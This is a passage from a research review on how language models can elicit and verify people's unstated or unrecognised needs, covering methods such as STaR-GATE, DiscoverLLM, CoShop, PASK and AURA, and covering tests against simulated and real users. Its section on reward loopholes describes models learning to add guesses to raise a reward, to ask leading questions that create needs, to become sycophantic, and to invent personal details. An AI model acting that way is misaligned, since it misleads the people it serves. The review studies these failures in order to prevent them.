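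A large N yields better examples of what the model already writes, but it does not replace varied candidates. The assumption of a shared ranking also excludes the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied.

#### Staying close to the current model

There is also a case for keeping comparisons close to the model's usual answers. Reinforcement learning penalises drift from the starting model, so training mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. Comparisons among those answers concern the choices it will face. Gölz and colleagues' example of exponential loss shows how badly training can go when nearly all comparisons involve a response the model almost never writes. Fresh samples can keep the comparisons relevant as training changes the model.

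This argument is strongest when the aim is to refine a model whose range of answers already suits its users. If people choose only among answers close to what the model usually gives, their choices cannot reveal demand for answers it never gives. Community Alignment's first turns offer three varied answers and one default, which is a sensible compromise, although Zhang and colleagues did not test whether that proportion is best. The varied answers came from the same model, which suggests that it can produce some of the missing answers when prompted differently.

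#### Letting people reject or rewrite the answers

A voter who clicks "both are bad" does not say which answer was less bad. Chen and colleagues suggest asking, for each pair, both which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a comparison system that makes a smaller improvement by having separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad".

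Developers would still have to account for rising standards. Chen and colleagues did so by estimating each month's shift from other pairs of unchanged models. This reduced the average upward trend for a model from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. They add that developers should not always remove the shift, because it may reflect a real change in what people need.

Annotators can also supply the missing option. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot with about 200 people in each country. Participants who liked none of the answers to a prompt could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers sorted these responses by the values expressed in them to help decide which dimensions to study.

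Editing takes less work than writing from scratch, and each edit shows directly what the annotator wanted changed. But the option set is again implicit in both editing and writing. An annotator who leaves an answer alone may be satisfied, busy or unsure how to improve it. What people write also depends on their skill, much as the joystick limited what Jonnavittula and Losey's users could demonstrate. Someone may recognise a good explanation of a tax rule without being able to write one. Written answers are therefore most useful for finding new kinds of response to add to the pool for other annotators to compare.

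### Looking for options that never appeared

Voters can usually see every candidate, but Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that annotators see only samples from an unlimited range of responses. To find gaps in that sample, a developer needs some idea of what to look for. Zhang and colleagues could count missing traditional answers because the World Values Survey had already identified traditional values as important. The PRISM comparisons alone would not have suggested that category.

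Logs from a live system can show how often each option appeared, whether the system chose what to show based on predicted tastes, and how often people rejected everything. If the system shows some options at random, the logs can also show how people respond to options it would normally hide, but not how they would respond to options that were never available.

Written comments can sometimes reveal a preference for a kind of response that people were never shown. In PRISM, where annotators could comment after a conversation, one complained that the model "was missing asking me questions". Annotators can't express that wish by choosing among candidates if every candidate answers immediately instead of asking a question first.

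## Training language models to ask about unmet needs

The PRISM annotator who wanted the model to ask questions had noticed a need that no candidate response met. Standard training may be part of the reason. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) cites earlier research that linked RLHF to fewer follow-up questions. Researchers now train models to ask questions, usually by having them question a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with assigned preferences.

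How much a question can help depends on what the person already knows. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to recommend hiking boots. That person could have three kinds of need.

| Kind of need | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated: the person knows the need but has not mentioned it | Wide feet | A direct question |
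| Unserved: the person knows the need, but nothing on offer meets it | Boots they can resole at home, which no shop sells | A direct question, although no recommendation will then satisfy them |
| Unrecognised: the person would recognise the need only on seeing it met | Deep lugs, the ridges on the sole, which the person has never heard of | An example or an explanation |

A shop may well stock wide boots. An unstated need can therefore go unmet simply because the assistant doesn't know about it.

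### Choosing the most informative question

Many methods choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about what the person wants. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe and the designer lists four equally likely needs: the dish should be quick, cheap, healthy or impressive enough for guests. Entropy, written H, measures the uncertainty in bits. Here it is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions that each split the list in half would settle the matter. The expected gain from a question is

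H(needs) − Σ P(answer) H(needs | answer),

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

| Question | Who would say yes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Are you short of time or money? | People who need a quick or cheap dish | 1 bit |
| Are you cooking for guests? | People who need an impressive dish | 0.81 bits |
| Do you like ice cream? | Half the people with each need | 0 bits |

A "yes" to the question about guests would remove all the uncertainty, but it has only a 25% chance. A "no" would leave three possible needs, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits.

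The ice-cream question is adapted from *BED-LLM* (2025), a method that uses expected information gain to learn unstated preferences. The ice-cream answer is as hard to predict as the answer about time or money, so a method that scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would give both questions the same score.

Suppose the person is cooking for a father who has trouble swallowing and needs soft food. None of the four listed needs makes that more or less likely, so asking about it has an expected gain of zero and the model never asks. When the person truthfully says that they are not short of time or money and are not expecting guests, the model assigns all its probability to the one listed need that remains, a healthy dish. The learner that wrongly counted option C as available also drew a confident but false conclusion from accurate data.

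The designer could add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of 10%. If people with an unlisted need would also answer "no" to both questions, the probability of "something else" rises to 31% after those answers. The higher probability might prompt the model to ask an open question, but it doesn't indicate what the need is.

Language models, rather than the designer, can write the list. *CLAIM* (2026) has several models answer a request, groups answers with similar meanings and calculates the entropy across the groups. It then simulates the user's reply to each possible question and picks the question that reduces the entropy most. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), a language model scores a set of hypotheses about a respondent's views and asks about the one with the highest score. Both methods address unstated needs, but neither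 assigns value to finding a need outside its list. A person might still mention such a need in reply to an open question, but the methods cannot account for this when choosing what to ask.

Information gain also doesn't measure how much the answer matters. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected improvement in the final result. If someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. In the recipe example, a question that separates "quick" from "cheap" has no value if the same omelette would satisfy both needs.

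### From prompting to training

Early work prompted models to ask questions without training them to do so. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. It then predicted how the same people would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants across these three topics and six methods of eliciting preferences, including having people write a prompt or label examples.

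GATE often predicted people's judgments better than prompts they had written themselves, and people reported that it took less effort. It mainly addressed unstated needs, but participants said that its questions raised considerations they had not anticipated, which suggests that it uncovered some unrecognised needs too.

STaR-GATE turned the idea into a method for training models to ask about unstated needs. Andukuri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 110 personas and an ideal response to each task, tailored to each persona. Training then repeats the following steps.

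1. The model that is learning to ask holds ten short conversations about a task with a simulated user who has the persona.
2. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable, according to the original model.
3. They train the original model on the questions from that conversation and on a response that the current model writes after it.
4. The newly trained model holds the next round of conversations.

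After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The third step includes a response because a model trained only to ask questions may lose the ability to answer.

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) removes facts from a user profile one at a time and trains a model to ask the question that would recover each missing fact. The simulated user does not answer questions that the profile does not cover, much as the recipe model could not use an answer about swallowing.

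CollabLLM, also from 2025, scores a response by simulating the rest of the conversation. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, its reward combines task performance, efficiency and engagement, and its developers tested it with real users on open-ended writing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoverLLM* that it assumes users have fully formed goals, which makes it a method for needs that users already have but haven't stated.

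### Recovering details that researchers have hidden

In the most detailed study of unstated needs, Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask questions before an image generator draws a picture. Their method requires only detailed written descriptions of photographs, not human conversations.

1. A language model splits a description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"
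2. The software hides between 1 and 15 details, and a language model rewrites the rest as a natural request.
3. The assistant sees only the request. It asks one question for each hidden detail, and a simulated user who has the full description answers.
4. The assistant writes a new description, and another language model checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is the share recovered.
5. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request. Training makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

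Comparing attempts at the same request largely cancels out the credit for details that the assistant could have guessed.

On 78 new photographs, the original model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking and not from better guessing. When the simulated user could lose patience and stop answering, the trained model still recovered 69.1%. A second version trained with impatient users did no better with them, recovering 65.9%.

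#### Deciding when to stop

In another test, the assistant chose when to stop asking questions, up to a limit of twice the number of hidden details. Both trained versions asked too few questions, getting between 0.45 and 4.78 fewer answers on average, depending on the version and the user's patience, and recovering 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. These differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, which suggests that the assistant stopped too soon rather than asking worse questions. The number of questions was always fixed in training, so the assistant had never practised deciding when to stop.

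#### A test with people

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, each of whom did three rounds with the original model and three with the trained one. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, described it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote the final description for the image generator.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
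|---|---|---|
| Gain in the description's similarity to a full reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The gains measure how much better the final result was than what the participant's first description would have produced. Participants got better results in less time with the trained model, although they had more to read and write.

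These results are good evidence that a skill learned from simulated users can carry over to real people. However, the similarity scores compare embeddings and do not measure whether people liked the images more. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they were aware of their needs even when they had not stated them. They also decided when to stop, so the study did not test whether the assistant could judge this well.

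### Needs that people recognise only on seeing them met

DiscoverLLM trains models to uncover unrecognised needs. Its simulated user has a tree of needs, from vague to specific, and can express only those it has discovered. Suppose the user knows that a poem should include an animal but hasn't realised that the animal should be a cat. If the model asks what kind of animal, the user can't say. If the model drafts a poem about a dog, the user realises that the animal should be a pet, and only then is able to discover that it should be a cat.

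A model can reveal a need by meeting it in a draft or by asking about it specifically. Several near misses can also reveal it. The reward is one point for each need revealed in a turn, minus up to one point for excessive length. A language model builds the trees by listing the requirements that an existing story, article or drawing satisfies, then making them progressively vaguer.

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B uncovered 35.2% of unmet needs in creative writing, or 39.0% when instructed to help the user explore. After training, it uncovered 45.2%. These scores exclude needs that every model or no model found. The gains were uneven, and training did not improve Llama 3.1 8B in technical writing.

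CollabLLM, which started from the same Llama model, uncovered 37.3% of the needs in creative writing, slightly less than the 38.2% for Llama without extra training. Kim and colleagues explain that CollabLLM mainly asks clarifying questions, which these simulated users often could not answer. Training a model to uncover unstated needs may therefore not help with unrecognised ones. The test doesn't show that CollabLLM is worse overall, because Kim and colleagues designed it around unrecognised needs.

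The researchers also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models. Of the trained model's users, 84% rated it 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with instructions. If each group had 25 people, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants said the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

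#### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues studied unstated and unrecognised needs together. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its price, neckline and material. Participants could state a preference immediately or first ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They gave a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any stated preference, so these figures do not show that the preferences were stable or would have affected a purchase.

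The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers based on real records of clothing purchases and film and book ratings. An assistant talks to a shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the item the real person bought or rated highly. The simulated shopper judges the items only by features it has learned to care about, so it may overlook the right one.

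No model succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference, but only 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. The five models tested asked questions and showed examples, but did not explain technical features unprompted. Their descriptions of examples also tended to repeat features the shopper already knew. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

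Saracay and colleagues did not train the models for this task, and developers have since released stronger ones. The results therefore show a weakness in how those models talked to shoppers, but they do not establish a limit on what training could achieve.

### Offering help without asking

An assistant can also infer a need from context instead of asking. In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called IntentFlow to follow a transcribed conversation and decide after each segment whether to help or stay silent. It might explain a term during a lecture or warn of a risk during a meeting. Most of these needs are merely unstated, but a warning about a risk the person has not noticed addresses a need they did not recognise.

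Training began with about 100,000 synthetic examples and continued with reinforcement learning on 2,000 real sessions. The people in those sessions, or others who knew the subject, edited draft lists of what would have been useful at each point. Part of the reward depended on the format and timing of the model's output. The rest came from a judge model, which scored each offer of help from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the listed need, how reasonable it was and how necessary.

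Xie and colleagues tested the model on another 100 sessions with 3,936 segments; help was needed in 41.9% of them. They gave the model separate scores for helping when help was needed and staying silent when it wasn't.

| Model | Helped when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the starting model | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
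| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |

The separate scores are useful because an assistant that never spoke would score 100% on silence without helping anyone. They also show how often a good model would interrupt. At these rates, IntentFlow would speak up needlessly in about 9% of segments, or roughly five times in a half-hour conversation of 60 segments.

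The evidence from users is more limited. Twenty people rated the system in each of three settings and mostly gave it scores of 3 or 4. Some gave it 1 or 2 for help with daily life, where needs are more open-ended.

#### Looking up what the person may really want to know

*AURA* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) studies the unstated needs behind simple questions. For example, someone who asks where Lin Wei is may want to know whether she is free to talk. The method prompts a language model, without further training, to guess the unstated need and rate from 0 to 1 how far it is from the literal question. The rating sets the maximum number of facts the assistant may look up before it answers.

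The researchers wrote 100 questions set in a simulated town, each with a hidden need. AURA scored 0.804 out of 1 for addressing these needs, compared with 0.733 for a standard agent that looked things up without first guessing the need. An agent with no access to private facts scored 0.223.

The gain depended heavily on the kind of need. AURA did best when the person really wanted to know whether someone was available, scoring 0.29 higher than the standard agent. For hidden goals, it scored 0.09 lower. In one hidden-goal case, it used all its lookups on one character and missed what the person wanted to know.

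AURA also recommends which facts to look up, but this seems to have hurt performance overall. A simpler version that used the rating only to limit the number of lookups scored 0.827, significantly higher than the full system. The rating was also a poor guide to how much lookups would help, since questions with higher ratings tended to benefit less from them.

Eight people then compared AURA's answers with the standard agent's while looking at the true facts. They rated AURA significantly lower for factual accuracy and found no significant advantage in other respects. Its answers were nearly twice as long, and the researchers concluded that more of what it said was unsupported by the facts it had looked up.

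### What the rewards may teach instead

AURA's score for addressing hidden needs did not penalise unsupported claims, so a model trained on such a score could learn to mention every need a person might have. Other rewards for elicitation have similar loopholes.

Saracay and colleagues argue that simulated users who can answer everything reward a model for asking people too many questions. In CoShop, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm preferences that shoppers had already stated clearly. For example, when one shopper asked for a film with a strong female lead, it asked how strict that requirement was. The benchmark does not show whether training caused this behavior.

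Limiting the number of questions can encourage longer ones. Pranav M R and colleagues fixed the number but did not penalise length, and their trained models asked simulated users questions that averaged 22 to 37 words longer than the original model's. They also checked whether the models were exploiting the simulated user, which was told to reveal one detail at a time. It revealed two or more hidden details in 31% of its answers to the main trained model, but the model had asked about 99% of the details it revealed, either specifically or by topic. The model therefore seems to have learned to ask useful questions, some broad enough to draw out several details at once.

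#### Leading questions

A simulated user with a fixed list of needs can ignore a suggestion that isn't on the list, but real people may agree to things they don't care about. Suppose 10% of customers want recycled packaging, and all of them say yes when an assistant suggests it, as do 40% of the others. Then 46% of customers say yes, but only 22% of those wanted it beforehand. A reward for getting people to agree would count all of them as having a need that the assistant discovered.

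Checking answers against a hidden list avoids that mistake, but it does not teach the model to stop leading people, because simulated users with fixed needs are never swayed. DiscoverLLM's simulated users can discover only needs already in their trees. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form their wants during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over those wants.

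#### Invented needs

In STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues tried training the model directly on the ideal responses, and it began to make things up in its answers. GPT-4 had written those responses with access to the full persona, so they could include details that the questions had never uncovered. Imitating them probably taught the model to assert personal details it had not learned. Training the model on its own responses was the better choice.

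In *PASK*, a judge model gives an offer of help three scores. An offer that addresses a plausible but invented need could earn two of them, for seeming reasonable and necessary, even if it does not match the listed need. Another part of the reward checks timing, so the risk of interrupting limits how much a model can gain from such offers.

The reward in *Learning to Clarify* counts the hidden details in the final description but subtracts nothing for details the person did not want. A model could therefore raise its reward by adding guesses until some of them matched. The trained model learned to do little of this, since it recovered no more hidden details than the original model when it asked no questions. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to do it more. Designers could prevent this by checking every added detail against the full description and deducting points for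 those that contradict it.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

With simulated users, researchers know exactly what the model had to find. They can count how much it recovered, compare that with guessing, and run about 150,000 practice conversations, as Pranav M R and colleagues did, which no study could do with real people. The method works well for testing whether a model asks useful questions about facts that someone knows and would share.

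A simulated user has only the needs that someone wrote down or that a language model invents during the simulation. Most of the written lists of needs in these studies came from things that already existed.

| Study | Kind of need | Source of the needs |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | Unstated | Personas written by GPT-4 |
| *Learning to Clarify* | Unstated | Descriptions of existing photographs |
| DiscoverLLM | Unrecognised | Existing stories, articles and drawings |
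| CoShop | Unstated and unrecognised | Features of items that people had bought or rated highly |
| *PASK* | Mostly unstated | Draft lists edited by people |
| AURA | Unstated | Questions and hidden needs written by the researchers |

None of these tests measures how well a model handles unserved needs. In CoShop, the catalogue always contains the right item, so an assistant can never score by correctly telling a shopper that nothing suitable exists. Researchers could remove the target and its close substitutes for some shoppers, then reward the assistant for reporting that nothing fits and describing what is missing, and penalize it for saying so when the item is there. This fairly small change to an existing benchmark would encourage models to look beyond the options on offer, although the missing items would still be products that someone had once made.

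Using language models as both user and judge can also hide errors. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that models can generally uncover unstated preferences, though their success varies widely between tasks. It relies on GPT-4o to play the user and judge the results. If both roles share a mistaken assumption about what people want, a model that learns the same assumption will score well, and the simulation won't reveal the error.

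The studies with people reduce this worry for unstated needs, because the trained image assistant helped participants who usually answered only a few questions, even though its simulated user in training had answered every one. For unrecognised needs, the small difference in DiscoverLLM's ratings is much weaker evidence. Researchers also can't tell from a person's approval at the end of a conversation whether the model uncovered a need or suggested it, so they need other checks, such as expert judgment or what the person does later.

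## Testing whether an elicited need is real

Suppose an assistant questions a hiker and concludes that the hiker wants boots they can resole at home, which no shop sells. Researchers usually test an inferred preference by checking whether it predicts new choices, but nobody has made any choices about these boots. The hiker's purchases would be the same whether the need was real or the assistant had invented it.

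Researchers therefore have to produce the evidence themselves. The table ranks five tests from weakest to strongest by how close each comes to showing that people take the missing option when it is available and still want it afterward.

| Test | How an imaginary need could pass |
|---|---|
| Recovering details that researchers hid in advance | The hidden list is wrong about what people want |
| Agreement with expert analysts | The need sounds plausible to experts, but customers don't have it |
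| The person's own endorsement | The person agrees out of politeness, or because the question suggested it |
| Choices with real stakes | The description appeals to people more than the product would |
| Supplying the option and seeing who keeps it | People keep it out of habit or inattention |

The order has exceptions. When a need depends on technical knowledge, an expert's judgment can be worth more than the person's own. For example, a mountain guide may know better than a new hiker which sole is safe on wet rock.

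### Recovering hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an image assistant that had to recover details that software had removed from a description. This kind of test gives an exact score, but only for needs that somebody has already written down.

The answer key may also differ from people's own idea of success. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. An automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Later audits found faults in the benchmark's tasks and checks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

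A more basic requirement is that a model reach the same conclusion when someone expresses the same wish in different words. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares. One share (IS) comes from differences in what users want, another (AS) from different phrasings of the same request, and the rest from variation between answers to an identical prompt. Their index of intent comprehension is the harmonic mean of IS and IS/(IS + AS). For example, if IS is 0.5 and AS is 0.2, then IS/(IS + AS) is 0.71 and the index is 0.59.

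Researchers tested five open models from the LLaMA 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 estimation questions about subjects such as travel and personal finance. Each question had 12 versions that differed in an important fact, and ten paraphrases made by translating it through several languages and back into English. Differences in intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models' answers and about 50% in the other three models' answers. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing.

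The index measures consistency, which Kunievsky and Evans distinguish from correctness. An assistant that always recommended waterproof boots to people who wanted replaceable soles could score well, as long as it responded differently to other wishes. The index can show that an elicitor's conclusions depend on wording, but it can't confirm that a need is real.

### How simulated users differ from people

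Most tests of recovery use simulated users, who tend to be easier to help than people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave more information at once and complained less. Short messages made up 1% of those from GPT-4o and 29% of those from people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

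In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with records of real chats and found a similar gap. Their measure is 0 when two sets of users behave in the same ways equally often. Two sets of real users scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, while the closest simulators scored 0.246 and 0.411. The simulators matched people's requests fairly well. They differed more in style and in how they responded during a conversation, and an elicitor's success depends heavily on those responses.

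Simulated users are better at representing groups than individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset to talk to four models and rank them. GPT-4o then played each person, using their demographic details and their own description of their values. The simulated rankings closely matched the overall popularity of the four models. But GPT-4o identified a person's favourite only 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32% when it held its own conversations with the models. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Such simulations may help developers compare two elicitors overall, but they are a poor check on whether a particular person has a need.

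A method that works in simulation may also fail with people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two ways of learning someone's preferred style from their edits. With simulated users, after a single edited summary, both methods beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 people, one method showed no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other improved, but all eight people who used it seemed to be just deleting sentences, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

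Developers are trying to build better simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one to show 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. In eight environments, agents that practised with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. This result is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it seems, because Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave alike. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) takes a more direct approach by having people who use coding agents mark each message from a simulated version of themselves. Some found the messages too formal or wordy, and some said the simulator kept requesting something they would have stopped requesting. Such persistence could make a passing wish look like a firm need.

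### Agreement with experts

Experts can judge needs that nobody wrote down in advance. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) used twelve interviews of about an hour each, in which staff at the cybersecurity company eSentire described their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first listed the software requirements that staff had stated outright. It then inferred latent requirements, which nobody had stated, from the problems staff described and a list of the company's tools. For instance, after a discussion of how team leads assess analysts, it suggested software to transcribe recorded calls and check their quality.

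For the stated requirements, the researchers compared the model's output with a list that company experts had checked. At the best of four settings, 73% of the model's 22 items were on the list, and the model missed none of the listed requirements. Those figures don't apply to the latent requirements, because nobody had a complete list of them. Instead, two eSentire experts from outside the research team rated 104 latent requirements by how much time they would save. On average, they expected 75% to save time. Their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

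The 75% is a forecast of usefulness, and the study did not measure time saved. It also had no baseline, so it does not show whether the experts would have approved just as many ideas if the model had seen only the list of tools and no interviews. Mixing in ideas generated from the list alone, without telling the experts which they were, would show how much the interviews contributed.

Market researchers have used blind comparisons to test a similar skill. They read reviews and interviews and write "customer needs", short statements of a benefit that don't specify which product would provide it. For example, an analyst read a complaint that a new toothbrush had no 30-second timer and derived the need to know how long to spend on each step of oral care. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Vicuna 13B, on examples from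 ten earlier studies by a market research firm. Three professionals from the firm then judged customer needs based on 150 sentences from wood stain reviews, without knowing who or what had written each need.

Evaluators accepted about 80% of the human analysts' statements as customer needs, a slightly higher share of the fine-tuned model's, and a far lower share of the original model's. The fine-tuned model also found 84.6% of the 117 distinct needs on a combined list, while the analysts found 48.7%. This comparison favours the model because it processed all 14,341 review sentences, while the analysts read a selection of 1,000. Even so, the analysts' list was far from complete, so a need missing from such a list may still be real.

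Experts judge a need partly by its phrasing, and the model had learned to phrase needs as the firm does. When Timoshenko and colleagues gave it the last line of *A Tale of Two Cities*, in which a man is about to die, it returned the customer need "a better rest". In the main test, the professionals also checked that each need followed from the review, which guards against such inventions, but they could not check whether other customers shared the need.

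One client, a professional body called the Product Development and Management Association, learned from interviews that newcomers felt like outsiders because established members knew one another and spoke in acronyms. In response, it changed its events and how it integrated new members. Timoshenko and colleagues call many of the changes successful, but the details are confidential, so readers can't tell whether more newcomers joined or stayed.

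### The person's own endorsement

A person can reject a need that sounds plausible to everyone else. What people say they want can also be stable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their descriptions, written two years earlier, of how an AI system should behave. Most (92%) agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it, mostly in small ways. But participants had written these descriptions themselves, and people may be less committed to a need that an assistant has put into words for them.

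In the same study, models trained on human preferences became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Among conversations of the same length, people rated the more sycophantic ones higher. An elicitor trained to win endorsement could learn to flatter too. Approval was also a poor guide to behaviour. People wrote first, or most, to the model they said they liked best in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance.

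An easy control is to show each person some needs that the assistant inferred for somebody else. If people endorse 70% of the needs inferred for them and 55% of those inferred for a stranger, only the 15-point difference is evidence that the assistant understood them as individuals. Some of the 55% may still be real needs, since strangers can share them.

### Choices with real stakes

People can endorse a need without having to pay for a product that meets it. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they offered when they might really have to buy. On average, people overstated their willingness to pay by 21%. This gap, called hypothetical bias, was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. Contrary to the advice in pricing textbooks, it was also about 10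 percentage points larger when researchers inferred willingness to pay from choices among hypothetical products than when they asked people directly.

If hikers say they would pay $121 for boots they can resole, the average bias implies they would actually pay about $100. A maker with costs of $110 a pair would go ahead based on the stated price and lose money. Reducing every stated price by the average bias would help, but the right correction varies by product, and these boots are probably a specialty good.

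Schmidt and Bijmolt note that all methods of measuring real willingness to pay require a finished product, but a small batch may be enough. A bootmaker could produce ten pairs, ask a thousand hikers to state the most they would pay, and pick ten of them at random. Each of the ten would have to buy a pair if a randomly drawn price was no higher than their stated maximum. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly used random sums to give students a reason to answer honestly.

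### Lead users

Sometimes a few people have already made the missing option for themselves. The innovation researcher Eric von Hippel uses the term "lead users" for people who face a need before most of the market does and would gain a lot from meeting it. A guide who has worked out how to resole old boots has spent time and money on the problem, which is stronger evidence of a real need than a survey answer. Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, used lead users' ideas to design new software for laying out circuit boards. A representative sample of users strongly preferred the resulting concepts, which suggests that others will sometimes want what lead users need. But these users were judging concepts, so hypothetical bias could affect their preferences too.

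The best-known commercial test took place at the manufacturer 3M. Gary Lilien and colleagues reported in 2002 on five product ideas from lead-user projects and 42 from the company's usual methods, all of which 3M had funded. The average lead-user idea had forecast fifth-year sales of $146 million, about eight times the $18 million for the average conventional idea. These were the company's own forecasts, not actual sales. 3M also did not assign teams to the two methods at random, so better teams may account for part of the difference.

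### Supplying the option

The most direct test is to supply the option and watch what people do. BART's opening exposed a mistake about walking to stations that McFadden's team could not have found in data on earlier journeys.

A first purchase may reflect novelty or good advertising, so researchers also need to see whether people keep the product. If a subscription renews automatically, people may keep it only because they have forgotten about it, like the inattentive Medicare customers in Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's study. A fair test therefore requires people to renew actively.

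Low uptake is also ambiguous, so supplying the option is better at confirming a need than at ruling one out. If the new boots are stiff and cost $300, hikers may not buy them even though they would love to replace their own soles.

### When questions create the preference

Even a choice with real stakes does not show that the preference existed before anyone asked. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of gambles such as these:

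- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Many people chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. No single reward function fits both the choices and the prices, because they rank the gambles in opposite orders.

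Many psychologists have concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Questions meant to discover a need could therefore create it. A hiker may start to care about repairs after answering five questions about them, or to want lighter boots after answering five about weight.

Saracay and colleagues accept that people construct preferences and argue that assistants should help them do it. But in their CoShop benchmark, every preference a simulated shopper forms fits the item the shopper is meant to find, and the shopper never changes its mind. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an assistant is talking people into things.

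A constructed preference can still be worth acting on. Someone who learns what deep lugs do and then wants them has a good reason, and would probably reach the same view after any accurate explanation. A preference that changes with the order of the questions is a much weaker guide for a bootmaker. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying the order and format of the questions and asking again some weeks later. A small influence could change people's choice between the gambles because their average payoffs were almost identical ($3.95 and $3.94). It should be harder for a question to create or erase a strong need.

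### When people no longer want what they can't have

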